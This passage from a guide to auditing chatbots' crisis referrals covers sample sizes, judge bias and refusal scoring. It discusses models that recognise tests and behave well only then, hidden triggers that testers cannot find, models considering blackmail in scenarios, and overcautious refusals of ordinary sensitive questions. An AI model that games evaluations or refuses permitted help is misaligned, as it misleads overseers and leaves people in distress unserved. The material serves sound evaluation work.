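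## How many queries are needed, and what finding no failures shows

Splitting the results at a change leaves the group with only 50 replies from each version of Chatbot A. A result of 48 referrals out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 99.5%. The number of messages needed ranges from a few hundred to several hundred thousand, depending on the claim.

### What a clean result rules out

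Suppose the group sends Chatbot A 500 new distress messages and gets 500 referrals. The failure rate may still be above zero, because a chatbot that fails occasionally can get through 500 messages by luck. If it fails on each message with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

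For 500 messages, *p* is about 0.6%. If the failure rate were higher, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time, so 0.6% is a 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of messages gives almost the same answer. A clean run on the group's original 100 messages would rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to published safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520, and one that fails once in 10,000 would have a 95% chance.

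For more common failures, a clean run is strong evidence. Kaur compares a given failure rate with half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times on average in 520 prompts. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the clean run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, which is hardly worth reporting.

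When a test does find failures, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact range for the rate. Chatbot A's five failures in 100 messages imply a true rate between 1.6% and 11.3%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower limit is always zero when a test finds no failures.

### Looking for rare failures

By the same formula, if a failure happens once in 100,000 messages, the group needs to send 299,572 messages for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the pace of Wang and colleagues' website tool (150 queries every three hours, or 1,200 a day), that would take about 250 days, and the provider would probably have changed the product several times by then. Testing through an API is faster, within the limits set by the provider's contract.

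Even rare failures can matter. If a chatbot receives a million messages a week from people in distress, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means ten failures a week.

### Telling two systems apart

Comparing two systems usually takes more messages than showing that one of them seldom fails. Suppose Chatbot A really fails 6% of the time and Model C 10%. The group wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it sends different messages to each system, the number it needs per system is

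*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With failure rates of 0.06 and 0.10, the required sample size is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1464 / 0.0016, or about 720 messages per system.

With 100 messages per system, the power is about 18%, so the group would probably miss the four-point gap. At that sample size, a gap has to be at least 7.5 points to count as significant, so any significant result in the right direction would make the true gap look nearly twice as large as it is.

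Sending the same messages to both systems helps if they tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose both fail on 4% of messages, only Chatbot A fails on another 2%, and only Model C fails on another 6%. The failure rates are still 6% and 10%, but a paired comparison needs only about 385 messages.

| Aim | Messages per system | Time at 1,200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out failure rates above 0.6%, if nothing fails | 500 | 10 hours |
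| 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure | 2,995 | 2.5 days |
| 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 failure | 299,572 | 250 days |
| 80% chance of telling 6% from 10%, unpaired | 720 | 14 hours |
| 80% chance of telling 0.5% from 1%, unpaired | 4,670 | 4 days |

Kaur examined eight published test suites and found that their statistical power to distinguish a 0.5% failure rate from a 1% rate ranged from 15% to 59%. Most were still large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence if no failures occurred, which takes 299 prompts. A suite can therefore be large enough to put an upper limit on one model's failure rate but too small to show which of two models fails less often.

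### Why 1,000 replies may count as 238

The group might try to reach these numbers by sending 200 messages five times each. The result is 1,000 replies, but replies to the same message tend to be alike. The within-prompt correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike. It is 1 if repeating a message always gives the same result, and 0 if two replies to one message are no more alike than replies to two different messages. For *N* messages sent *R* times each, the effective number of independent observations is

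*NR* / [1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*]

If *ρ* is 0.8, the effective number is 1,000 / 4.2, or about 238. More repeats would add almost nothing, because the effective number cannot exceed *N*/*ρ*, which is 250 here. The group could reach an effective number of 250 by sending 250 different messages once each.

A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for some tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompt wordings. The median correlation was 0.74, and individual models ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Referrals may vary more from run to run, since the study used code and a low temperature of 0.3. The group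 can estimate its own *ρ* by sending each message two or three times in a pilot.

The right margin of error also depends on whether the group wants to draw conclusions about only the messages it tested or about new ones too. Zhou and colleagues found that treating every run as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for claims about new problems. The same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary for claims about the 99 problems tested, because the choice of problems was no longer a source of uncertainty. Repeated runs can therefore give a very precise estimate of Chatbot A's referral rate on the group's 200 messages while leaving its rate on other people's messages uncertain.

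Repeating messages also helps find those that fail only sometimes. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests didn't get the same label every time (refusal, partial help or full help). Some of these changes came from the model that assigned the labels, not from the replies. If Chatbot A fails on a message one time in ten, five repeats have a 59% chance of missing the failure.

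Results for different messages can also be correlated if the messages share a writer or a template. *ρ* then measures how similar the results are within each source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines how the choice of sources affects precision, and warns that standard corrections tend to understate the uncertainty when there are few sources. Suppose 20 clinicians each write 25 of the 500 messages, and *ρ* within each clinician's messages is 0.1. The effective number of independent messages is then about 147. If Chatbot A passes all 500, a statistical model with a separate failure rate for each clinician's messages gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the overall failure rate, twice the bound for independent messages.

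Published reports don't always give enough information to make these corrections. Kaur describes Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. If one such response was enough to count a prompt, the share of these responses could be from 0.24% (four of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640).

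### A failure that is rare in tests and common in use

All these calculations apply only to messages like the ones in the test. Kaur points out that finding no failures in a test puts no upper limit on failures in real use unless there is reason to think the messages in real use are like those in the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how wrong an auditor can be when the messages differ.

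Suppose a chatbot fails only in conversations of more than 40 messages. These make up one in 10,000 of the auditor's tests, but one in 20 real conversations with people in distress. Srivastava calls the condition that sets off the failure a trigger, and uses these symbols:

- *m* is the number of test queries, here 1,000.
- *ε* is the probability that a test query meets the trigger, here 0.0001.
- *δ* is the probability that a real conversation does, here 0.05.
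- *L* is the loss gap, the difference in average harm with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here it is 1, because the chatbot always fails when the trigger is present and never fails otherwise.

A passive auditor draws queries at random from a fixed test set. For this auditor, the worst-case expected error in estimating harm in real use is at least

(*δL*/4) × (1 − *ε*)ᵐ

In the example this is 0.0125 × 0.905, or about 1.1 percentage points.

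The proof compares a chatbot that always gives a referral with one that does so in all but long conversations. Their failure rates in real use are zero and 5%. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test conversations is long, in which case the two chatbots behave identically and the auditor has to give the same estimate for both. Because the true rates are 5 points apart, the average error of that estimate over the two chatbots is at least 2.5 points. This reasoning would support a bound twice as high as Srivastava's, whose proof includes only part of the error.

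An adaptive auditor chooses each query after seeing the earlier replies. The bound for this auditor is much weaker:

(*εL*/4) × (1 − *mε*)

With the same numbers, it is only about 0.002 percentage points. To stop the auditor from guessing the trigger, the proof places it at random among all possible inputs. On average, real users then encounter the trigger as rarely as testers do, so the gap between testing and use disappears. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a thoughtful auditor would miss a failure that is common in use. For example, an auditor who suspected that long conversations were a problem could test some.

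Srivastava also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some triggers can be common in use and practically impossible for testers to find. Such triggers require real inputs to contain something that only the holder of a secret key can produce, which ordinary users' messages don't. A company could add a hidden marker to every conversation on its website, but an auditor who tested the website would get the marker too.

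The bounds also describe the worst case, as Srivastava acknowledges. They don't imply that typical models behave like the two chatbots in the proof, which are identical until the trigger appears. A real chatbot that fails after 40 messages might already be getting worse after 20, and an auditor could notice.

Choosing better messages can help the group far more than sending more of them. An auditor would need about 30,000 queries from the original test set for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger, but only 59 if the queries came from real conversations. If the group can't get real conversations, it can make sure that each condition it worries about appears often in the test, then reweight the results.

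Srivastava contrasts these limits with what a white-box auditor can do using a probe, a tool that reads the trigger from the model's internal activity. But this auditor may also sample from real use, which the black-box auditor can't do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of seeing the weights. Even with a perfect probe, the theorem's guarantee requires nearly a million samples from real use, and as many from testing, to estimate harm to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A black-box auditor with the same access to real conversations could score the replies and take the average, and a standard bound for averages shows that about 18,000 conversations would be enough. An auditor with a probe might need far fewer samples than the theorem's figure, so this doesn't make probes useless, but it does show that much of the advantage comes from access to real conversations.

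### Systems that recognise a test

The trigger could also be the absence of a test. If a system always recognised tests and behaved well only during them, *ε* would be zero and *δ* would be one. With a loss gap of 1, Srivastava's passive bound would be 25 percentage points, no matter how many queries the auditor sent.

Current models recognise tests often, but not always. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues treat these scores as upper limits on how well models recognise tests without being asked, assuming the models answered honestly.

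Models sometimes remark, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a safety organisation, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs when tested for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training.

However, a model can recognize a test without saying so, and most recognition may go unspoken. Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in both the internal activity and the text of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed only internal signs, 0.8% only spoken ones and 0.3% both, so someone who read only the text would have noticed about one in seven of the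 turns with clear signs. In June 2026 Anthropic again described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized", and its report on Claude Sonnet 5 found significantly more spoken recognition than in earlier models.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognised the scenarios, which invited it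 to commit blackmail or attempt murder. The group's messages are far more ordinary, and none of these studies measured referrals. Still, a hundred neatly written pleas for help, each in a new chat on a new account, don't look much like normal use.

Black-box testers may still catch a chatbot that behaves well when it recognizes a test, if it sometimes fails to recognize one. If Chatbot A behaved badly whenever it classified a conversation as real use, and misclassified one test in ten, 29 tests would give the group a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The group wouldn't learn from the failure that test recognition was involved.

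The group could also check how test-like its messages seem by showing Chatbot A each conversation in a separate chat and asking whether it came from a test. Li and colleagues found that questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another, so the group should try several questions. It could then rewrite the most test-like messages to sound more natural, without changing the problem they describe, and compare the referral rates. A drop would suggest that the original test overstated how often Chatbot A makes referrals, though the rewriting might also have made the distress harder to notice.

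Another option is to replay real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. The new model classified these conversations as tests about as often as it did real traffic, and much less often than it did traditional evaluations. But one forecast, of how often the model would use web search as a calculator, was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation didn't match the real product closely enough.

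Outsiders don't have recent ChatGPT logs, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with about 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. Regenerating only the last reply avoids leaving later messages that no longer make sense. The predictions for 19 kinds of failure, including poor responses about mental health and self-harm, were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, or 4.0 when the judge wasn't given the model's reasoning. If the replay gave a failure rate of 1%, a fourfold error would put the real rate at 0.25% or 4%. That's accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to tell 6% from 10%. Errors were far larger for failures connected with tools and long tasks. OpenAI also ran the replies through its full safety system, which outsiders may not get through the API.

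Black-box testers can't measure or suppress a system's recognition that it is being tested if its output doesn't show it. The group could try to do both with Model C. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models it examined. If suppressing such a signal reduced Model C's referrals, Model C's test score would be suspect, but this wouldn't be evidence about Chatbot A.

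### Choosing queries during the audit

An auditor can save queries by using earlier replies to choose what to ask next. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces BAFA, a method that does this for fairness audits of systems that give each text a score, such as how hateful a comment is. BAFA estimates how much better the system ranks texts about one group of people than texts about another.

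BAFA uses surrogates, small models trained to imitate the system under audit. It works in rounds:

1. It sends the system a first batch of texts and records the scores.
2. It trains two surrogates that both roughly match the scores so far. One makes the fairness gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible, so the true gap should lie between them.
3. It finds the texts on which the two surrogates disagree most, and sends those to the system next.
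4. It repeats the last two steps until the range is narrow enough.

In one test, the researchers audited a hate speech classifier that they ran themselves and had deliberately made biased. BAFA needed 144 queries to reduce its average error to 0.02, whereas random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. In the second test, which used GPT-4.1-mini to guess people's occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and balanced sampling needed 1,748, about five times as many. When an error of 0.05 was acceptable, the numbers were 148 and 212, so BAFA's extra work was hardly worthwhile.

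Hartmann and colleagues attribute some of BAFA's difficulties in the second test to the surrogate, which was much smaller than GPT-4.1-mini and had a different design. For the first 100 to 120 queries, BAFA did worse than simple sampling. Its range also contained the true gap less often than in the first test, where it did so more than 95% of the time. An auditor who knows little about a commercial system can't easily tell how well a surrogate matches it, so they should treat the range as a rough guide.

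In its current form, BAFA doesn't suit the group's audit. It needs numerical scores and a large pool of texts with known correct answers (about 50,000 in each test), while the group counts referrals and has a few hundred messages. BAFA also takes a lot of computing, so it makes most sense when queries are the main expense.

The group could still search adaptively for failures, for example by having a clinician try different ways of describing the same despair. The share of failures in such a search wouldn't estimate how often Chatbot A fails, because the clinician is looking for weak spots. If the search finds no failures, the number of messages can also mislead. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, basing each on the replies so far, has run one trial, not 100.

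One trial can still be informative if the search is good at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose the search would find a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of nine. If it would instead find a failure in 85% of safe systems, the factor is only 1.5.

To estimate the first figure, the group needs a system it knows is unsafe, which it can make from an open-weight model. It could retrain a copy of Model C to stop making referrals after the tenth message, then ask several clinicians who don't know about the change to search the copy for failures. If nine out of ten miss the problem, finding no failures in Chatbot A is very weak evidence that it is safe.

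## Scoring the answers of unlike systems

All of the group's counts so far assume that somebody has sorted every reply correctly. That is easy when a reply gives a helpline number, but harder when Chatbot A says only that it can't discuss the subject, or when Model C writes three fluent paragraphs about something else. Neither reply contains anything dangerous, so a scheme that counts only harmful replies treats both as successes, and it would give a perfect safety score to a chatbot that never replied at all.

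### What to do with refusals

Suppose the group writes another 100 messages in which people in distress ask a sensitive question, such as whether they can drink alcohol while taking their medication. A good answer gives accurate safety information and names a source of help. In a refusal, the chatbot says only that it can't help. A harmful answer gives dangerous advice.

| | Chatbot A (product) | Model C (open model) |
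|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 36 | 88 |
| Refusals | 60 | 4 |
| Harmful answers | 4 | 8 |
| Harmful answers per message | 4 / 100 = 4% | 8 / 100 = 8% |
| Harmful answers per answer given | 4 / 40 = 10% | 8 / 96 = 8.3% |

Chatbot A has a lower rate of harm per message but a higher rate per answer. A regulator who wants to know how many people receive dangerous advice needs the rate per message. The rate per answer suits claims about how far people can trust the answers they get. A charity deciding which system to recommend would care more about good answers, where Model C leads by 88 to 36.

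Another problem with the rate per answer is that the two systems answered different messages. Suppose Model C answered all 40 messages that Chatbot A answered, and five of its answers to them were harmful. Model C's rate on those messages is then 12.5% and Chatbot A's is 10%, so the order reverses again. The group should report this matched comparison too, and acknowledge that 12 harmful answers in total are too few to establish any of these differences in harm.

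Whether a refusal counts as safe depends on the claim being made. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that most studies of attacks on chatbots equate safety with refusing, and that researchers increasingly question this. A bare refusal fails someone in distress, but one that includes a crisis number may be good enough. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a multilingual testing exercise, separately measures how often models refuse and how helpful their refusals are.

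Published refusal rates also use different denominators. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, reports that refusals made up 77.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's safe replies on sexual and vulgar content. This figure can't be compared with another study's refusal rate if that rate is a share of all replies.

### When a model fails to make sense

Weak models can also look safe because they can't produce a usable answer. Azime, Alabi and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" in *AfriGuard* (2026). They tested models on safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages and in English translation. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each reply separately for risk handling, cultural understanding and language quality. In the African languages, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B scored 47.1 out of 100 for risk handling but only 6.4 for language quality. In English it scored 66.9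 and 53.7.

Many of the garbled replies would have passed if they had been scored only on whether the model helped with a dangerous request. That scoring would also have missed the improvement after Azime and colleagues trained two small models on their data, when proper refusals or redirections replaced replies that had failed to help only by accident. Both kinds of reply would be scored as "did not help". The large "nonsensical" category in the 2018 harassment study had a similar problem.

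The group can avoid this by recording several facts about each reply and combining them later:

1. Did a complete reply arrive, or did the user get an error, a blocked message or half a sentence?
2. Does the reply make sense as a response to this message?
3. Does it answer, refuse, or do some of each?
4. Does it name a source of help?
5. Does it contain anything harmful?

More categories usually mean more disagreement about borderline replies. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) had two models sort over 7.1 million replies into three categories. The models agreed substantially more on borderline replies when the researchers reduced the categories to safe and unsafe. But a two-way split that counts refusals as good answers would score Chatbot A at 96 and Model C at 92, and hide their largest difference, which is how often they refuse.

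### One comparison, three judges

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of categories. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tested whether Gemini and ChatGPT moderate their replies more on the web than through the API. In one week of October 2025, they sent 100 statements about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 by both routes. For each statement, judges decided which of the two replies was more moderated, or whether both or neither were. The judges were two of the researchers working together, GPT-4o, and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the number of statements on which each judge found one route more moderated:

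| Judge | Gemini, web | Gemini, API | ChatGPT, web | ChatGPT, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

For ChatGPT, the gap between the web and the API is therefore 2, 5 or 73 points, depending on who judged the same replies. Lipphardt and colleagues stress that all three judges found more moderation on the web. But if the two routes moderated equally, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 4 about 75% of the time, and at least as uneven as 18 to 9 about 12% of the time. Only Claude's verdicts give strong evidence of a gap, and Claude agreed with the researchers on only 14% of the ChatGPT statements.

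The researchers also used a classifier that labelled each reply by itself. It found more moderation on the web for ChatGPT (86% against 26%) but less for Gemini (78% against 89%). The classifier had been 98.7% accurate in earlier tests on its own kind of data, but that didn't guarantee it would agree with the other judges here.

GPT-4o found some moderation in 84% of Gemini's web replies and 75% of its API replies. In its ratings, the web reply was more moderated than the API reply for 18% of statements, and the API reply was more moderated for 9%. The abstract presents the 18% and 9% as the shares of replies that were moderated, which makes them easy to misread.

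Much of the disagreement came from the definition of moderation. In 54% of the cases where judges disagreed most, they differed over whether a caution counted as moderation or as responsible context. ChatGPT's web replies were also about twice as long as its API replies, which left more room for cautions, and Claude may have counted these as moderation more readily. The group would face the same difficulty if it asked judges whether a reply was "supportive". Asking whether the reply names a specific service the user can contact leaves much less to interpretation.

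### Judges and their relatives

A model judge may favour replies from its own developer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers measured bias as

average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

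A positive result means that the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. Because every judge ranked the same answer, writing well does not by itself raise a model's measured bias. Claude Opus 5, for instance, ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also tended to rank it first, and its bias was just under one place.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria and asking only for an overall ranking made little difference, with an average bias of 1.26 places. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which model's ranking was closest to expert opinion.

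Judges also favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models without showing any judge its own answers. Judges gave their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same family. A simpler comparison, between each judge's support for its own family and its support for the rest, had made Qwen look very biased and Yi almost unbiased, but much of that difference arose because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

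These studies asked judges to choose between answers, while the group needs a yes or no for each reply. The evidence of bias is weaker when judges score each reply separately. When the judges in the medical study gave scores instead of ranks, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a five-point scale. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges being more lenient toward models from their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. The group should still use a judge from a developer that made none of its four systems, since this is easy to do.

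If the group compares replies in pairs, it should show each pair in both orders. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The choice of judges still matters when there are several, because the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of the results relative to a balanced panel.

### Hiding the source and the formatting

Human and model judges should score replies in random order without knowing which system wrote them. In the medical study, revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 places. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling work as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who produced it. Hiding the source removes that effect, though judges may still recognise a familiar style.

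Commercial chatbots often use headings, bold type and links, while a small research model may produce plain paragraphs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that such formatting can distort a judge's scores, and that a model may format its refusals differently from its answers. The group should convert every reply to plain text, remove the system's name, and delete any reasoning that an ordinary user wouldn't see. It should replace a helpline banner with a plain sentence giving the same information.

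Length is harder to hide. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places better, although longer answers may also have been more complete. The group could test whether length affects its own scoring by adding a paragraph of harmless padding to 50 replies and scoring them again. If length has no effect, the number of referrals shouldn't change.

### When the judge refuses

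A model judge may refuse to score the replies that matter most. Lipphardt and colleagues had planned to use Gemini as a judge, but it blocked every attempt to assess moderation. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) found a less obvious case while testing a Brazilian model. Their judge refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever the reply. The provider's API returned each refusal as a normal response, not an error, so the software dropped those questions from the total. The researchers had to correct eight earlier reports.

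In the group's main test, Chatbot A made referrals in 95 of 100 replies. If the judge refuses to score eight replies, including four of the five without a referral, the result becomes 91 out of 92, or 99%. A person should score the missing eight. If nobody can, the group should report that the true figure lies between 91% (if none of the eight contains a referral) and 99% (if all of them do).

Model judges may also be too generous to refusals. Menezes and colleagues cite a study in which model judges rated refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than people did. This bias would favour a cautious commercial product over an open model that answers nearly everything. They cite another study in which rewording the judge's instructions changed the measured rate of harmful replies by up to 24.2 percentage points. The group should therefore use practice replies to settle the judge's instructions,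 then keep them fixed.

### Measuring and correcting a judge's mistakes

Using the same judge for every system doesn't make the comparison fair if the judge makes different mistakes on each. Two rates describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. If the true rate of harm is *r*, the judge will report on average

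sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two systems are each harmful half the time and a judge is right about 80% of the replies from both, yet the judge reports 46% harmful for one system and 60% for the other. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second. Equal overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to make the scores comparable. The paper also describes two real judges that often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but seldom made this mistake with other models.

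*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate the two rates from replies that both people and the judge have scored. Rearranging the formula then gives the corrected rate:

*r* = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For both systems in the example, this is 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. But if the auditor had applied the first system's error rates to the second, the result would have been 0.44 / 0.60, or 73%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises auditors to justify any use of shared error rates. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero.

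The group's main test has only 400 replies. At a minute per reply, two clinicians could each read all of them in about seven hours, and the group wouldn't need a model judge. For larger tests, the clinicians should score a sample from every system. A random sample of 50 replies from Chatbot A would contain only two or three failures, so the group should add replies that the judge marked as failures and reweight the sample to account for the added replies.

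The clinicians should work separately before discussing anything. The two researchers in the moderation study decided together, so their agreement on 96 of the 100 statements is weak evidence that other people would decide the same way. Having two people grade every reply, as in the delusion study, at least makes disagreement measurable. Even specialists can differ a lot. When two researchers labelled 400 pairs of answers for Awuni and colleagues, they agreed on 266, with a kappa of 0.48. If the group's clinicians do no better on referrals, the group should rewrite the definition before testing a model against their scores.

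### Errors in the audit's own software

Even a good judge can't help if the software gives it the wrong text. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, looked for such errors in their own work. They were checking five safety benchmarks with two small open-weight models and 200 questions from each benchmark. They changed the questions slightly to see whether scores moved only when the meaning did. Along the way they found five kinds of error that a reader could not have detected from the published numbers:

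- **Changes that never happened.** One script was meant to relabel the answer options in two benchmarks, but the scoring program built its own prompts and ignored the new labels. In that program, 100% of the "changed" questions were identical to the originals. A check on a different part of the software had put the figures at 0.2% and 1.8%.
- **Answers that the software couldn't read.** On one benchmark, a program that searched for the chosen option found it in only 44% of replies. It marked the other 56% wrong.
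- **Scoring that broke the benchmark's rules.** One model appeared to score 99% for fairness. The program had treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice, so the model was preferring stereotypes almost every time.
- **Broken pairs.** An early version estimated uncertainty by resampling the original and changed questions separately, although they came in pairs.
- **A measure that didn't suit the benchmark.** On a test of social bias, one model's score didn't move at all when the questions named different groups. That could mean a fair model or a useless test. The model was also right only 34% of the time with three options, so it may have been guessing.

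A repair introduced one of these errors. A new scoring program examined only the model's 50 most likely next words, which usually included neither of the two it needed, so the program used a default answer. The researchers noticed the error only when they looked at the underlying probabilities.

The researchers then applied six checks to the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and no combination qualified as confirmed evidence. Three were ineligible, three relied on unvalidated scoring, two failed a numerical check and two were exploratory. None could have passed, because the researchers had not fully implemented every check, so the result doesn't discredit the benchmarks. A study of two models also can't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

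The group's software could easily go wrong in similar ways. A script that adds typos might save the new messages but send the old ones. A search for phone numbers might find "988" in Chatbot A's replies but miss "nine eight eight" in Model C's, so that a difference in style would be scored as a difference in referrals. To catch such errors, the group can compare the text it sent with the text it meant to send, and run 20 replies with known scores through the whole process after every change. Li and colleagues also recommend publishing a log of errors that lists the cause of each, the systems it affected, and the results before and after the repair.

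### Testing the scoring without an answer key

An audit may cover a language or field in which nobody has labelled replies. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, propose three checks for this situation and apply them to SimpleAudit, their free testing tool. In SimpleAudit, one model plays the user, a second is under test, and a third scores the conversation for severity from 0 to 4. The tool then converts these scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

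Scores should first distinguish between models that are known to differ in safety. One study compared ordinary models with copies altered so that they no longer refused harmful requests, using eight Norwegian scenarios and ten runs of each set-up. With reasonably capable judges and simulated users, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered one 89% to 100% of the time.

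The scores should also depend mainly on the model under test. The researchers measured this with partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that no factor explains. It was 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the simulated user and 0.25 for the judge. (These values needn't add up to one.) The model under test mattered most, but changing the simulated user or the judge could still change a score noticeably.

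Finally, repeated runs should give similar scores. For ordinary models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and a nine-run average differed by 0.9. The second figure understates the error because the nine runs were among the ten. If the runs were independent, a ten-run average would typically be off by about 2.8 points.

The choice of judge mattered most for serious failures. The smallest judge rated 44% of them as minor or as no failure, compared with about 10% for the larger local judges. The reference ratings came from GPT-5, not a human expert, and GPT-5's own repeated ratings differed by this much 4% of the time.

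Gautam and colleagues then compared two open-weight models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. At the largest size, Borealis scored six points higher overall and had fewer critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%). In the language scenarios, however, Borealis's rate of critical failures was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's, which an agency that saw only the overall score would have missed.

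Passing these checks shows that a scoring method responds to something real, but not that it measures the right thing. The altered models differed from the originals in how readily they refused, so a scorer that only rewarded refusals could pass the first check. It would also give the highest score to a chatbot that refused everyone in distress.

The group can test for this with three altered versions of Model C. One has a system prompt that tells it to answer warmly but never name a source of help, another is told to refuse every message, and the third runs at a temperature so high that it rambles. All three should score well below the original. If the version that refuses everything scores highest, the group needs to change the scoring before using it on Chatbot A.

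## What access beyond queries would add

Chatbot A gave no referral in reply to five of the group's 100 messages. Even if the group scored every reply correctly, it can't tell whether the model failed to detect the distress or a filter removed the helpline. It also can't rule out a much higher failure rate on some kind of message that nobody thought to send. More queries would settle part of this, but the rest requires access to more than the replies.

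### Five limits of testing by queries

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits have five weaknesses:

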